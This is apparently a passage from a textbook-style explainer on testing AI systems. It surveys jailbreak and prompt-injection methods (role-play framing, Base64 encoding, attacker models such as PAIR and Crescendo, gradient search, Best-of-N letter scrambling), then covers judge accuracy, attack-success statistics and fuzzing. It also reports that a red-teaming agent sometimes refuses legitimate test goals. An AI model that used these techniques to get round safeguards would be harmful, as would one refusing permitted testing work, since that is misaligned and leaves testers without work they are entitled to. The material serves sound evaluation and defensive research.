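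Another method, which takes fewer resources, is to collect attack texts that worked before, insert the new goal, and have a program alter them by translating them, encoding them or wrapping them in a role-play. The alterations do not always help. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) tested Meta's model Llama Scout and reported that attacks giving the model a false role or framing succeeded 100% of the time. Unaltered attacks succeeded 80% of the time, and those encoded in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, 75%. This method is good at showing whether a known weakness remains, but it is unlikely to reveal a new one.

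Some methods use a second language model, called the attacker model, to write the inputs. In PAIR, the attacker model reads the target's reply after each attempt and rewrites the prompt. Tree of Attacks with Pruning develops several versions of the prompt at once and drops the less promising ones. Crescendo starts a conversation with harmless questions and moves step by step towards the forbidden request. All three methods need only the ability to send messages and read replies. On Llama Scout, Tree of Attacks needed an average of 25.4 trials per goal, and Crescendo needed 9.4.

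Attacker models can also find inputs that cause failures in agents that use tools. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that its attacking agent typically succeeded within two to five rounds in a simulated customer-management system. No single strategy was consistently best, so a team that relies on its favourite method will probably miss failures that another method would find.

Gradient-based search needs the model's weights. Testers pick a reply they want, such as one that begins by agreeing to the request, and compute how changing each token of the prompt would affect the probability of that reply. A program swaps in promising tokens, checks the result and repeats. Gradients give a far more detailed signal than a refusal does, but the resulting text is often gibberish that a person would notice. Dheekonda and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which such texts also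 worked on other families of models. An attacker who can't get the mail assistant's weights could therefore search on a public model and try the result on the assistant.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | What it tends to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | A chat window or an email address | Hours of skilled work | Failures that depend on context, and new kinds of attack |
| Mutated templates | The same | Low, often one call to the target per try | Known weaknesses, and gaps between languages or formats |
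| Attacker models | The same, plus a second model and usually a judge | Several model calls per try | Persuasive wording and attacks that build up over a conversation |
| Gradient-based search | The weights of the target or of a similar model | Heavy computation | Token sequences that few people would think of |

### The rise and fall of neuron coverage

Researchers have tried for years to give behavioural testers a signal as useful as branch coverage. The best-known attempt is neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced with their tool DeepXplore in 2017. For a set of test inputs T and a threshold t, it is

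coverage = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|,

where N is the set of neurons and out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x. DeepXplore altered an input so as to activate new neurons and, at the same time, to make several networks trained for the same task disagree. A disagreement meant that at least one network was wrong, so nobody had to label the altered inputs by hand.

Ordinary test sets seemed to leave much of a network unexercised. Pei and colleagues found that all 10,000 test images from a standard set of handwritten digits together activated only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. In 2018, the tool *TensorFuzz* applied coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks. Other researchers refined the measure of coverage, for instance by dividing each neuron's normal output range into sections and counting how many the tests reached.

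Researchers soon began to doubt that neuron coverage was a good measure of testing. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites an experiment in which 25 random inputs brought neuron coverage close to 100%, and misbehaviour still appeared after coverage was complete. The figure also depends heavily on the network and on the activation threshold above which a neuron counts as covered. In a small example with six neurons, the same activations can give 67% coverage at a threshold of zero and 17% at 0.75.

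DeepXplore and similar tools searched for errors while they raised coverage, so the search for errors alone might explain their early successes. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that this was the more likely explanation.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) examined whether neuron coverage is a good target for testing. They took two standard gradient-based attacks on image models and added a term that rewarded more varied neuron activity, which raised coverage. They varied the settings to produce 2,095 sets of test images for eight models, which recognised digits, classified photographs or steered a car. If coverage were a good target, the sets with higher coverage should have exposed more errors.

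Harel-Canada and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and error detection in only 2 of 64 results, and a negative correlation in 33. Higher coverage also went with less natural images in 44 of 64 results, which matters because an error on an image that no camera would produce is less informative. They found correlations, not causes, and do not call the measure useless, but their results are a good reason not to make higher neuron coverage the aim of a search.

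*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replicated the finding that gradient-based search exposes more defects than coverage-driven search. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* cites several studies that found no significant link between coverage and the number of errors on natural inputs, although a link appeared when the test sets included adversarial inputs.

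Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that high code coverage does not reliably mean that tests find more defects in ordinary programs either. Fuzzers still benefit from coverage because reaching a new branch often brings them closer to code they could not reach before, as in the password example. Activating a new neuron doesn't bring a test closer to unreached code, because the network computes all its layers for every input.

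### Coverage measures for language models

None of this early evidence came from today's language models. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tried neuron coverage on older or smaller language models, including BERT, T5 and a Llama model with 7 billion weights. Their version of the fuzzing loop started from 1,000 texts, replaced words with synonyms, changed tenses or repeated words, and kept a new text for further mutation if it raised coverage. In the classification tasks, a failure was a mutated text that kept nearly the same meaning but that the model put in a different class.

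| Guidance | Failures in 10,000 generated texts |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Neurons above or below their range in training | 1,815 |
| Neurons above their range in training | 1,801 |
| All three combined | 2,045 |

Plain neuron coverage found 15 more failures than the unguided search, a difference chance could easily produce. The combined measure found 456 more, an increase of 29%, which is worth having if there is enough computing time. On tasks where the model writes text, the combined measure took more than two hours.

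Another experiment suggests why the gain is limited. Ren and colleagues expanded a test set with texts that fooled a model, and separately with texts that had harmless changes. Coverage rose almost equally in both cases, with an average difference of 0.32%. It therefore depends mostly on whether an input is new and very little on whether the input causes an error. Coverage was a better measure of variety, and was usually higher for test sets that included more kinds of text.

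Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, try to remove the irrelevant activity. They run a small calibration set of harmful prompts through the model and record the activations of one layer as a vector h(x) for each prompt x. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then finds the main directions v₁, v₂, … in which these vectors vary. For a new test prompt, they compute

fⱼ(x) = vⱼᵀ(h(x) − μ₀),

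where μ₀ is the average vector of the calibration set. The result shows how strongly the prompt activates direction j, which they treat as a safety concept. Coverage depends on which concepts, and which combinations of them, the test prompts activate. Wei and colleagues report that successful jailbreak prompts raise the score, while duplicates and harmless prompts hardly do.

This is closer to what behavioural testers need, but it requires access to the model's internal activations, and the calibration set determines what the score measures. If that set contains requests for weapons and malware, testers can learn little about private mail from a high score. An instruction to forward a message is harmless in most emails, and whether it causes harm depends on who wrote the instruction and where the message goes.

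Most other recent proposals count categories of attack rather than examine the model's internals. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of six threat categories the tests triggered, and *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) counts across the categories of a safety policy and, optionally, across languages. *AutoPI* (2026) lists techniques for writing prompt injections and measures the share of them that succeeded at least once. It cites a data-leak attack whose success rate on GPT-4o rose from 0% to as much as 100% when testers recast it, so a team that tried only the original version would have reported that the model was safe.

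For the mail assistant, testers might combine five harms, four channels, ten techniques and three languages into a grid of 600 cells. An empty cell marks a combination nobody has tried, though even a full grid covers only the categories its authors thought of. Several of these measures count only successful attacks, so higher coverage can mean either a better search or a less safe model, as *Jailbreak-Zero* acknowledges. Low coverage is equally ambiguous, so testers should also report the cells they tried without success.

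In *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026) use "coverage" in yet another sense. They examine whether the tests for a program that a language model wrote from a prompt check every requirement in that prompt. In their example, the tests for a booking system run all the code but never check refunds. Their method directs a model's attention to one requirement at a time, and counts the requirement as covered if the model then gives a test a higher probability.

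On two sets of programming tasks, tests guided in this way revealed 49% and 57% of the faults, compared with 18% and 24% for tests guided by code coverage. The result concerns generated code, so it doesn't show that the method would work for a model's replies. But behavioural testers could apply the idea by hand if they listed every rule in the mail assistant's instructions and checked that at least one test tries to break it.

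### Hundreds of attacks in an afternoon

Automation has made behavioural testing much faster. The security company Dreadnode built an agent that takes a goal in plain language, chooses the attack methods, runs them and writes up the results. When Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers of Dreadnode tested it on Llama Scout, the agent pursued 68 goals involving harmful or biased content. It ran 674 attacks with 7,727 trials in about three hours, and the operator wrote no code. The researchers report an attack success rate of 85%.

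That rate may overstate how often the attacks worked. It matches the 573 "findings" divided by the 674 attacks, but the same results list only 401 full jailbreaks and 20 cases of partial compliance, together about 62% of the attacks. The other 253 attacks ended in refusals. If each attack produced at most one finding, 152 of the findings must have been refusals. The same model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the replies.

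Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The agent can misunderstand a goal or choose a poor strategy, automated judges make mistakes, and no fixed collection of attacks is complete. The three-hour test covered only three attack methods and five settings for altering the prompts, whereas a full assessment takes days. They also did not compare the agent's choices with those of human experts, so the test shows the agent is fast but not that it searches well.

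Dheekonda told Help Net Security (*AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*) that skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, context-dependent social engineering, and new kinds of attack. He also said that the agent sometimes refuses to build a legitimate test because its underlying model classifies the goal as harmful. A company that relies on such an agent may therefore test the most dangerous subjects least. Help Net Security adds that Llama Scout dates from April 2025, so the result is weak evidence about newer and stronger models.

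### Language models that look for software bugs

Language models can also help exploit testers by reading code, suggesting where a bug might be and writing inputs to reach it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, whose final results it announced in August 2025. Seven teams entered automated systems that combined language models with fuzzers and other program analysis tools. The systems worked without human help on real open-source software in which the organisers had planted vulnerabilities. Together they found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities and repaired 43. They also found 18 that the organisers had not planted.

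To prove a vulnerability, a system had to submit an input that triggered it. The organisers ran the program on that input and checked whether a sanitiser reported a violation. A model might describe a convincing bug that does not exist, but it received no credit without a working input. The Dreadnode test had no comparable check, because another model judged whether a reply was harmful.

The contest does not show how much the language models contributed, because fuzzers can find many such bugs without them. Its method of proof also favours faults that a sanitiser can detect. It would work well for an attachment that corrupts the mail assistant's memory, but not for the service account that can read every document. To confirm that fault, testers have to know which files each employee is supposed to read, and then show that an employee can get one he is not supposed to read.

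## Deciding whether an attack worked and how often it works

Testers need a way to tell whether each attack worked, which they call an oracle. The AI Cyber Challenge used a sanitiser as its oracle, and Dreadnode's test of Llama Scout used a second language model. Few people would dispute a sanitiser's report of a memory error, but two careful readers can disagree about whether a chatbot's reply was harmful.

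### Oracles for code and for behaviour

The simplest way to detect a fault in code is to see whether the program crashes, and a sanitiser also catches memory errors that don't cause a crash. To prove a break-in, testers often plant a file containing a long random string where only an intruder could read it, for instance next to the server's keys. A tester who can quote the string must have read the file, because nobody could guess it.

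These oracles seldom raise false alarms, but they miss many faults, such as a service account that can read every document. Testers need a written access rule before they can call that a failure. Exploit testing therefore depends on a policy too, though usually one that a program can check.

Behavioural testers can sometimes adapt the planted-file check from exploit testing. They put a random string in a private message and then search for it in the mail tool's log, which records what the assistant did even if the assistant reports something different.

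Most replies, however, require judgement. Suppose a company forbids its assistant to promise refunds that the company does not owe, and the assistant tells a customer complaining about a late delivery that the company "will make this right". One judge may read this as a promise of a refund and another as politeness. A more precise policy helps, for example one that counts a reply as a failure only if it offers a specific sum or service.

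### How accurate judges are

Many early jailbreak studies used a program that searched each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted every reply without one as a success, including nonsense and evasions. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, instead graded whether the model refused and, if it did not, how specific and convincing its answer was. On their 313 forbidden requests, the older automated methods rated jailbreaks as more successful than human graders did. Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks that got past a model's refusals tended to make its answers worse, so a reply could look compliant but be of little use to a criminal.

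The choice of judge still greatly affects the measured success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test that repeatedly sent the same requests unchanged. The success rate was 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases, 50% when the language model Qwen3 graded the answers, and about 42% in an informal manual review. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that two recent judges differed by about 30% in the success rates they gave for the same two models.

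In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI used a small language model to judge whether attacks worked. The model scored each reply for compliance, relevance to the attacker's goal, and how much of a list of harmful details it contained. A reply counted as a jailbreak only if it met the threshold on all three scores. To check the model's judgements, team members labelled 600 replies by hand. They were experienced red-teamers but not experts in chemistry or biology. Two people independently labelled a fifth of the sample and mostly agreed.

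The automated judge matched the human labels on 89.0% of the replies. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless replies but missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks. The error rates varied by subject. It missed 33% of jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. It wrongly flagged 7.6% of harmless replies about chemical threats, compared with less than 3% in every other field.

A judge with almost the same overall agreement as FAR.AI's can err in the opposite direction. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that take speech as input, a language model and human annotators labelled 500 replies and agreed on 90.8%. The model missed only 3 of 186 unsafe replies (1.6%) but wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones (13.7%), often because of their topic. Success rates from this judge are therefore probably too high, while those from FAR.AI's judge may well be too low.

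Overall agreement also depends on how many jailbreaks the sample contains. If only 1% of replies were real jailbreaks, FAR.AI's judge would agree with people about 97% of the time, because most replies would be harmless. It would still miss almost a quarter of the jailbreaks, and three out of four replies it flagged would be false alarms.

The judge's misses matter for FAR.AI's main result, a count of "universal" jailbreaks, which work on more than 75% of the goals in at least one field. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that actually worked on 90% of the goals would score about 69% with this judge and would not be counted. The published counts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

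### Scoring the request and the response separately

The same answer can be harmless for one user and dangerous for another. A port scanner, for example, finds a network's open entry points, which a security team may want to close and a criminal may want to use. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how graders at Scale AI, which sells red-teaming services, deal with this problem by giving each conversation two scores.

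The first score, the request posture, describes what the user asked for. Graders set it from the prompt alone, before they read the model's response, because they would judge the same prompt more harshly after seeing dangerous help than after seeing a harmless reply. They also ignore cover stories, so they score a request from someone who claims to be a penetration tester only on what it asks for.

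The second score, capability uplift, measures how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm. Graders judge this by how much work remains after the response. Someone who gets only an explanation must do the programming and then pick a system to attack, but someone who gets a working program only has to pick the system. Graders score the conversation as a whole because attackers may split a job into harmless-looking pieces.

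The scores together determine how serious a finding is. If the model produces a working scanner, the finding is medium when the user asked to check his own code and critical when he named a target. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure, which testers would miss if they scored only harmfulness.

Separate scores would help with the mail assistant too. An email that asks for "the latest contract" might come from a colleague or a stranger. Graders who have just watched the assistant send the contract to an outside address could easily decide the email was an obvious attack. If they score the email first, they have to judge it by what the assistant could have known when the email arrived.

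In September 2026, Scale sent six models 1,849 single-message prompts written by people. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for winning a model's cooperation. A language model judged each response and counted it as a violation if it was aimed at attack and specific enough to act on. The highest violation rate was 44%, for an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%.

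Judge error cannot easily explain a gap that large. The best two models had rates below 1%, so the judge can rarely have raised false alarms on them, because each one would have added to the rate. But it could have missed any number of violations. Single messages are also a mild test. Oathout and colleagues themselves advise testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs code, since attackers use it that way.

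### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If testers know how often a judge errs, they can correct the overall rate. Say they send the mail assistant 1,000 hostile emails and the judge flags 60 of the responses, or 6%. From a sample labelled by people, they estimate two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless responses that it lets pass. If t is the true failure rate, then

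observed rate = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t).

The first term counts real failures that the judge caught, and the second counts false alarms. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use this relation to show how a judge distorts success rates. Solving it for t gives the correction:

t = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

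Rogan and Gladen published the same formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, the true rate is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.87, or about 3.4%. The assistant therefore failed in about 34 of the 1,000 responses. The judge correctly flagged 31 of these failures and wrongly flagged 29 of the other 966 responses, so almost half of its flags were wrong.

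The result is very sensitive to the specificity. At 0.96 the true rate would be 2.3%, and at 0.98 it would be 4.5%. A hand-labelled sample of 100 harmless responses is too small to distinguish a specificity of 0.96 from 0.98. If the observed rate is lower than the judge's usual false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number. In that case the flags may all be false, or the judge may behave differently on this system than it did on the sample.

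For that reason, testers should label responses from the system they are testing, and from each kind of harm if they can. FAR.AI's overall specificity of 97.7% would be wrong for chemical threats, where it was 92.4%. The formula also doesn't show which flagged responses are false alarms. Testers can identify those by reading the flagged responses, but they will find missed failures only if they also read a random sample of the rest.

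### What repeated attempts do to the rate

An attacker whose first email fails can send another. Let p be the chance that a single attempt works. It fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one of them works is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If p is 1%, the chance is 9.6% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 99.3% after 500.

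Testers often know only the average p over many prompts, which can badly mislead them. Suppose two versions of the mail assistant both fail in 1% of single attempts. In the first version, every prompt has a 1% chance of working on each attempt, so about 63% of prompts work at least once in 100 attempts. In the second, 1% of prompts always work and the rest never do, so the share that work is still 1% after 100 attempts. Trying every prompt once can't distinguish the two versions, so testers have to repeat each prompt and record its results separately.

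Real systems lie between these extremes. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections worked on Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attack scenario had been equally hard and every attempt independent, the formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. Some scenarios were evidently much harder to break than others. Putting the average success rate into the formula gives an upper limit, because for a given average, repeated attempts succeed most often when all scenarios are equally hard.

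### Measurements of repeated attempts

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, showed that simple persistence can be an effective attack. Their program randomly scrambled letters, changed capitals or altered characters in a harmful request while keeping it readable. It sent the result to the model, had another model grade the reply, and tried new changes until one worked or it reached the limit on attempts. The test used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful tasks.

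With 10,000 attempts per request, the method succeeded on 89% of the requests for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate was 0.6% with a single plain request and 41% with 100 attempts. Reaching 50% on GPT-4o cost about nine dollars. Both models are now old, but the effect of repeated attempts is still relevant.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make mistakes. If its errors are independent, a judge with a specificity of 0.97 has a 95% chance of raising at least one false alarm over 100 harmless replies. Hughes and colleagues therefore read every flagged output themselves. They counted a reply as a success if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete, which is a more lenient standard than Scale's.

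In one set of tests, a successful prompt produced a harmful reply only about 20% of the time when it was sent again. Someone who retests a finding once and sees a refusal could wrongly conclude that the developers had fixed it. *The Great Pretender* (2026) examines a stricter measure, which counts a prompt only if it succeeds in every one of k attempts. A prompt that works 20% of the time would succeed in all five of five attempts about once in 3,000 such sets. This measure suits an attacker who has only one chance and needs a reliable method. An attacker who can keep sending emails needs only one success, although each failed email may alert somebody.

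In a later study, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried three attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, again with 159 HarmBench requests, and followed them over 1,000 attempts. Random text changes broke GPT-4.1-mini on 92.6% of the requests according to one automated judge and 88.6% according to another. ADV-LLM, an attack in which a trained model writes an addition to the prompt, did better on the first attempt, but the text changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, ADV-LLM had reached only 75.2% with the first judge. Ranking the two attacks by single attempts would therefore have given the wrong order for an attacker who keeps trying.

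Feng and colleagues explain the reversal by the way each attack's chances vary between prompts. They describe this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities between zero and one. It has two parameters, α and β, and α determines how quickly the share of unbroken prompts shrinks. If testers have measured the success rate after n attempts, they can estimate the rate after a larger number N:

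rate(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − rate(n)) × (n/N)^α.

For example, if 100 attempts break 60% of the prompts and α is 0.3, then 1,000 attempts should break about 80%. A larger α means the rate rises faster. This follows from Feng and colleagues' formulas, although one passage in their paper states the opposite.

Using 100 attempts per prompt, the method predicted the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method had an average error of 12.04 points. It used the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is a prompt's observed success rate and k is the number of attempts. This method assumes that a prompt with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. But a prompt that succeeds 0.5% of the time has a 61% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, and less than a 1% chance of producing none in 1,000.

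These figures count whatever the judge flagged. Over 1,000 attempts, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 would raise at least one false alarm on 63% of the prompts that the attack never broke. Findings also differ on how the success rate changes with the number of attempts. Hughes and colleagues found that success rates roughly followed a power law, a regular curve that they could extrapolate from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that the rate does not follow a clean power law, and attributes an apparent change in the curve at high numbers of attempts to the limited size of the datasets. Testers can use such forecasts to decide whether more attempts are worthwhile, but they should not report them as measurements.

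### When no attack succeeds

A test may also end without a single failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For small p, the bound is about 3/n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. No failures in 3,000 independent trials therefore gives an upper bound of about 0.1%.

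Public test sets are usually too small for a bound that low. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates bounds of 0.57% for a clean result on 520 prompts and 0.14% on 2,100, the largest set it reviewed. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 73.1% chance of passing all 313 StrongREJECT prompts. Very low rates are impractical to demonstrate, since a bound of one in a million requires about three million clean trials. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces this point to work on software reliability by Littlewood and Strigini in 1993.

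The trials also have to be independent. If testers send 30 different emails 100 times each, they have 3,000 trials but only 30 emails. Suppose 1% of all possible emails always break the assistant. There is a 74% chance that none of the 30 is among them, and repeating each email 100 times doesn't change that. With only 30 emails, the rule gives an upper bound of about 10% on the share of emails that break the assistant. An imperfect judge also raises the bound. If it catches only 76% of failures, a clean result on 3,000 independent trials gives a bound of 0.13% instead of 0.1%.

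Reports of a 0% failure rate often omit the information needed for such a calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a 0% reported without the number of trials or a rounding rule may not mean zero failures, since two failures in 500 trials also round to 0%. It also notes that developers count different things. One OpenAI result concerns repeated runs of a single task, while a Google report on Gemini counts a challenge as solved if at least one of 5 to 30 attempts succeeds, so neither gives a number of independent trials.

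The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios had been a random sample of all those that matter, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 2.3%. That is a good result, but it does not support the headline's suggestion that the problem may be solved.

An upper bound on the failure rate applies only to inputs chosen in the same way as the test's, whereas attackers search for inputs that make the system fail. The software developer Willison (2026) discusses an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts. By the rule of three, the failure rate for similar attempts would be below 0.05%, but Willison warns that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through. He advises against using such systems where a prompt injection could cause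 irreversible damage.

A low upper bound on the share of attacks that work can still allow for many working attacks. For FAR.AI's leaderboard, Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques in July 2026, and none was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The rule of three puts the share of universal jailbreaks among all combinations below about 0.3%. But there were more than 100 million possible combinations, so 0.3% would be at least 300,000. None of 500 combinations chosen by an expert was a universal jailbreak for either model, which is better evidence of resistance to a skilled attacker than more random draws would be. On SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, the same expert found 385 universal jailbreaks in 500 combinations, compared with 63 in the 1,000 random ones.

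### When two success rates are comparable

Companies and researchers compare attack success rates to argue that one system is safer than another, or that one attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft examined when such comparisons are justified. They treat a measured rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial estimates how future patients will fare. To define that probability, testers have to specify what counts as success, which population of harmful goals the test prompts represent, and the conditions the attacker works under, including the attacker's knowledge and resources.

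Two attack success rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. For example, comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one doesn't show which drug is better. The second, measurement validity, requires that each measured rate is a sound estimate of its probability. Larger samples reduce chance variation, but they can't make up for failing either condition.

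Chouldechova and colleagues found that a 2023 study compared success rates that clearly measured different things. The study reported rates of 0.89 for a method called Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, a gradient-based search, on a version of Llama 2. For GCG, the study ran 500 steps of the search on each prompt and then sampled one reply. For Generation Exploitation, it sampled eight replies per prompt at each of 49 sampling settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge to assess. A prompt with a 1% chance of working on each attempt would succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts about 98% of the time. The two rates therefore do not show which method is more effective.

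Chouldechova and colleagues tested whether the settings themselves mattered by sampling 49 replies to each of 100 prompts with every setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 0.2, except at the highest temperatures, where the sampling is most random. But the share of prompts that succeeded at least once rose substantially with temperature. Higher temperatures made some prompts less likely to work and gave many others a small chance instead of practically none.

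Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether elaborate jailbreaks work better than repeating the plain prompt. An earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods had given each method about 50 attempts per prompt but had tried the plain prompts only once. When they sent each plain prompt to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a high temperature, the success rate was 0.83. In the earlier study, the best method had reached 0.88 on that model, and most of the others had stayed below 0.6. The figures are not strictly comparable because the judges were not identical, but anyone who claims a better jailbreak should at least show that it works better than repeating the plain prompt.

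Definitions of attack success rate can differ in other ways too. The table shows the main choices for the mail assistant. In each row, the second version will usually give a higher rate.

| Choice | Stricter version | More lenient version |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | One email for each goal | At least one success in 50 emails for each goal |
| Wording | One template for all goals | A separate wording for each goal |
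| Development | Testers score the attack on new goals | Testers score it on the goals they used to develop it |

The choice of prompts can make a measurement of attack success invalid. The study of 17 methods used 160 prompts that supposedly violated AI providers' usage policies, but one of them asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten prompts on political activities and judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one, be borderline for seven and be clearly acceptable for two. A helpful answer to an acceptable prompt is not evidence that a model is unsafe. Comparisons between kinds of harm are also doubtful, because the prompts for one kind may be easier than those for another.

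The judge's errors can also distort a comparison between systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but it reports success rates of 60% and 46%. This would happen, for instance, if it caught 90% of successes and counted 30% of failures as successes on the first system, but 76% and 16% on the second. Using the same judge for both systems therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison. In one published comparison, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order.

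A judge's accuracy may also vary between attacks. Strings of gibberish can confuse a model into producing irrelevant text that the judge mistakes for compliance, so an attack that uses them may look stronger than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method, and correcting the success rates where the errors differ. They exempt tests that only aim to find examples of failure. An email that makes the mail assistant leak the director's messages is a problem for the company however often the attack works.

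Developers' reports rarely allow a fair comparison between models. In a survey of these reports, VentureBeat found that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 against prompt injection in four kinds of use and gave results for repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 on known attacks through connectors, which link the model to other services, and Google published no injection figures for Gemini 3. Success rates also vary by setting within one model. VentureBeat reports that an injection never worked on Claude Opus 4.6 in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model controlled a graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%.

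Comparisons on a common benchmark are better. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces results from a test by the security company Gray Swan. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. Both models faced the same number of attempts, so the first condition is much closer to being met. However, the figures come from Anthropic, which makes Opus 5, and a reader would still need to know how often the judge erred on each model.

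### Fuzzing is statistical too

Comparisons between fuzzers have contained similar mistakes. A fuzzer picks its mutations at random, so two runs on the same attachment code can find different bugs even if the code behaves identically every time.

Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, reviewed 32 papers on fuzzing and found problems in every paper's experiments. Most did not repeat their runs, and those that did used no statistical test to account for the variation. In Klees and colleagues' own experiments, results could differ substantially from run to run, so a single run might make the worse fuzzer look better. They recommend many runs of at least 24 hours each, with a statistical test of the difference.

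Testers can miscount flaws even when they have a reliable way to tell whether each attack worked. A common method treats two crashes as different if the inputs reached different parts of the code. In one program, this method counted more than 57,000 distinct crashing inputs, but researchers who applied the program's bug fixes traced them to nine bugs. Testers of model behaviour face the same problem when hundreds of successful attack emails exploit a single weakness.

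A long run that finds nothing new raises the question of whether to stop. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compared the problem to that of a biologist who catches insects and wants to know how many species are still missing. In fuzzing, a species might be a branch of the code or a path through it. If the biologist has caught many species only once, there are probably more to find. If he has caught every species many times, there are probably few. The Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, turns this into a formula:

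chance that the next input finds something new ≈ f₁ / n,

where n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of species that exactly one input has reached. If a fuzzer has sent two million attachments and 40 branches have each appeared only once, the chance is about 40 in two million, or one in 50,000. Testers can use this as an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a bug, provided that a bug would also count as something new.

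The estimate assumes that the fuzzer always draws its inputs in the same way, but a coverage-guided fuzzer changes how it draws them as it adds promising inputs to its queue and builds on them. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimates designed for unguided fuzzing substantially understate the risk in this case, so an engineer who relied on them might stop far too early. The paper introduces new estimates that account for this change.

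Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, found that twice as many machines find the same bugs about twice as fast. But finding each additional new bug in the same time requires multiplying the computing power again. A well-funded attacker may therefore find only a few bugs that the company's testers missed, though one can be enough for an attack.

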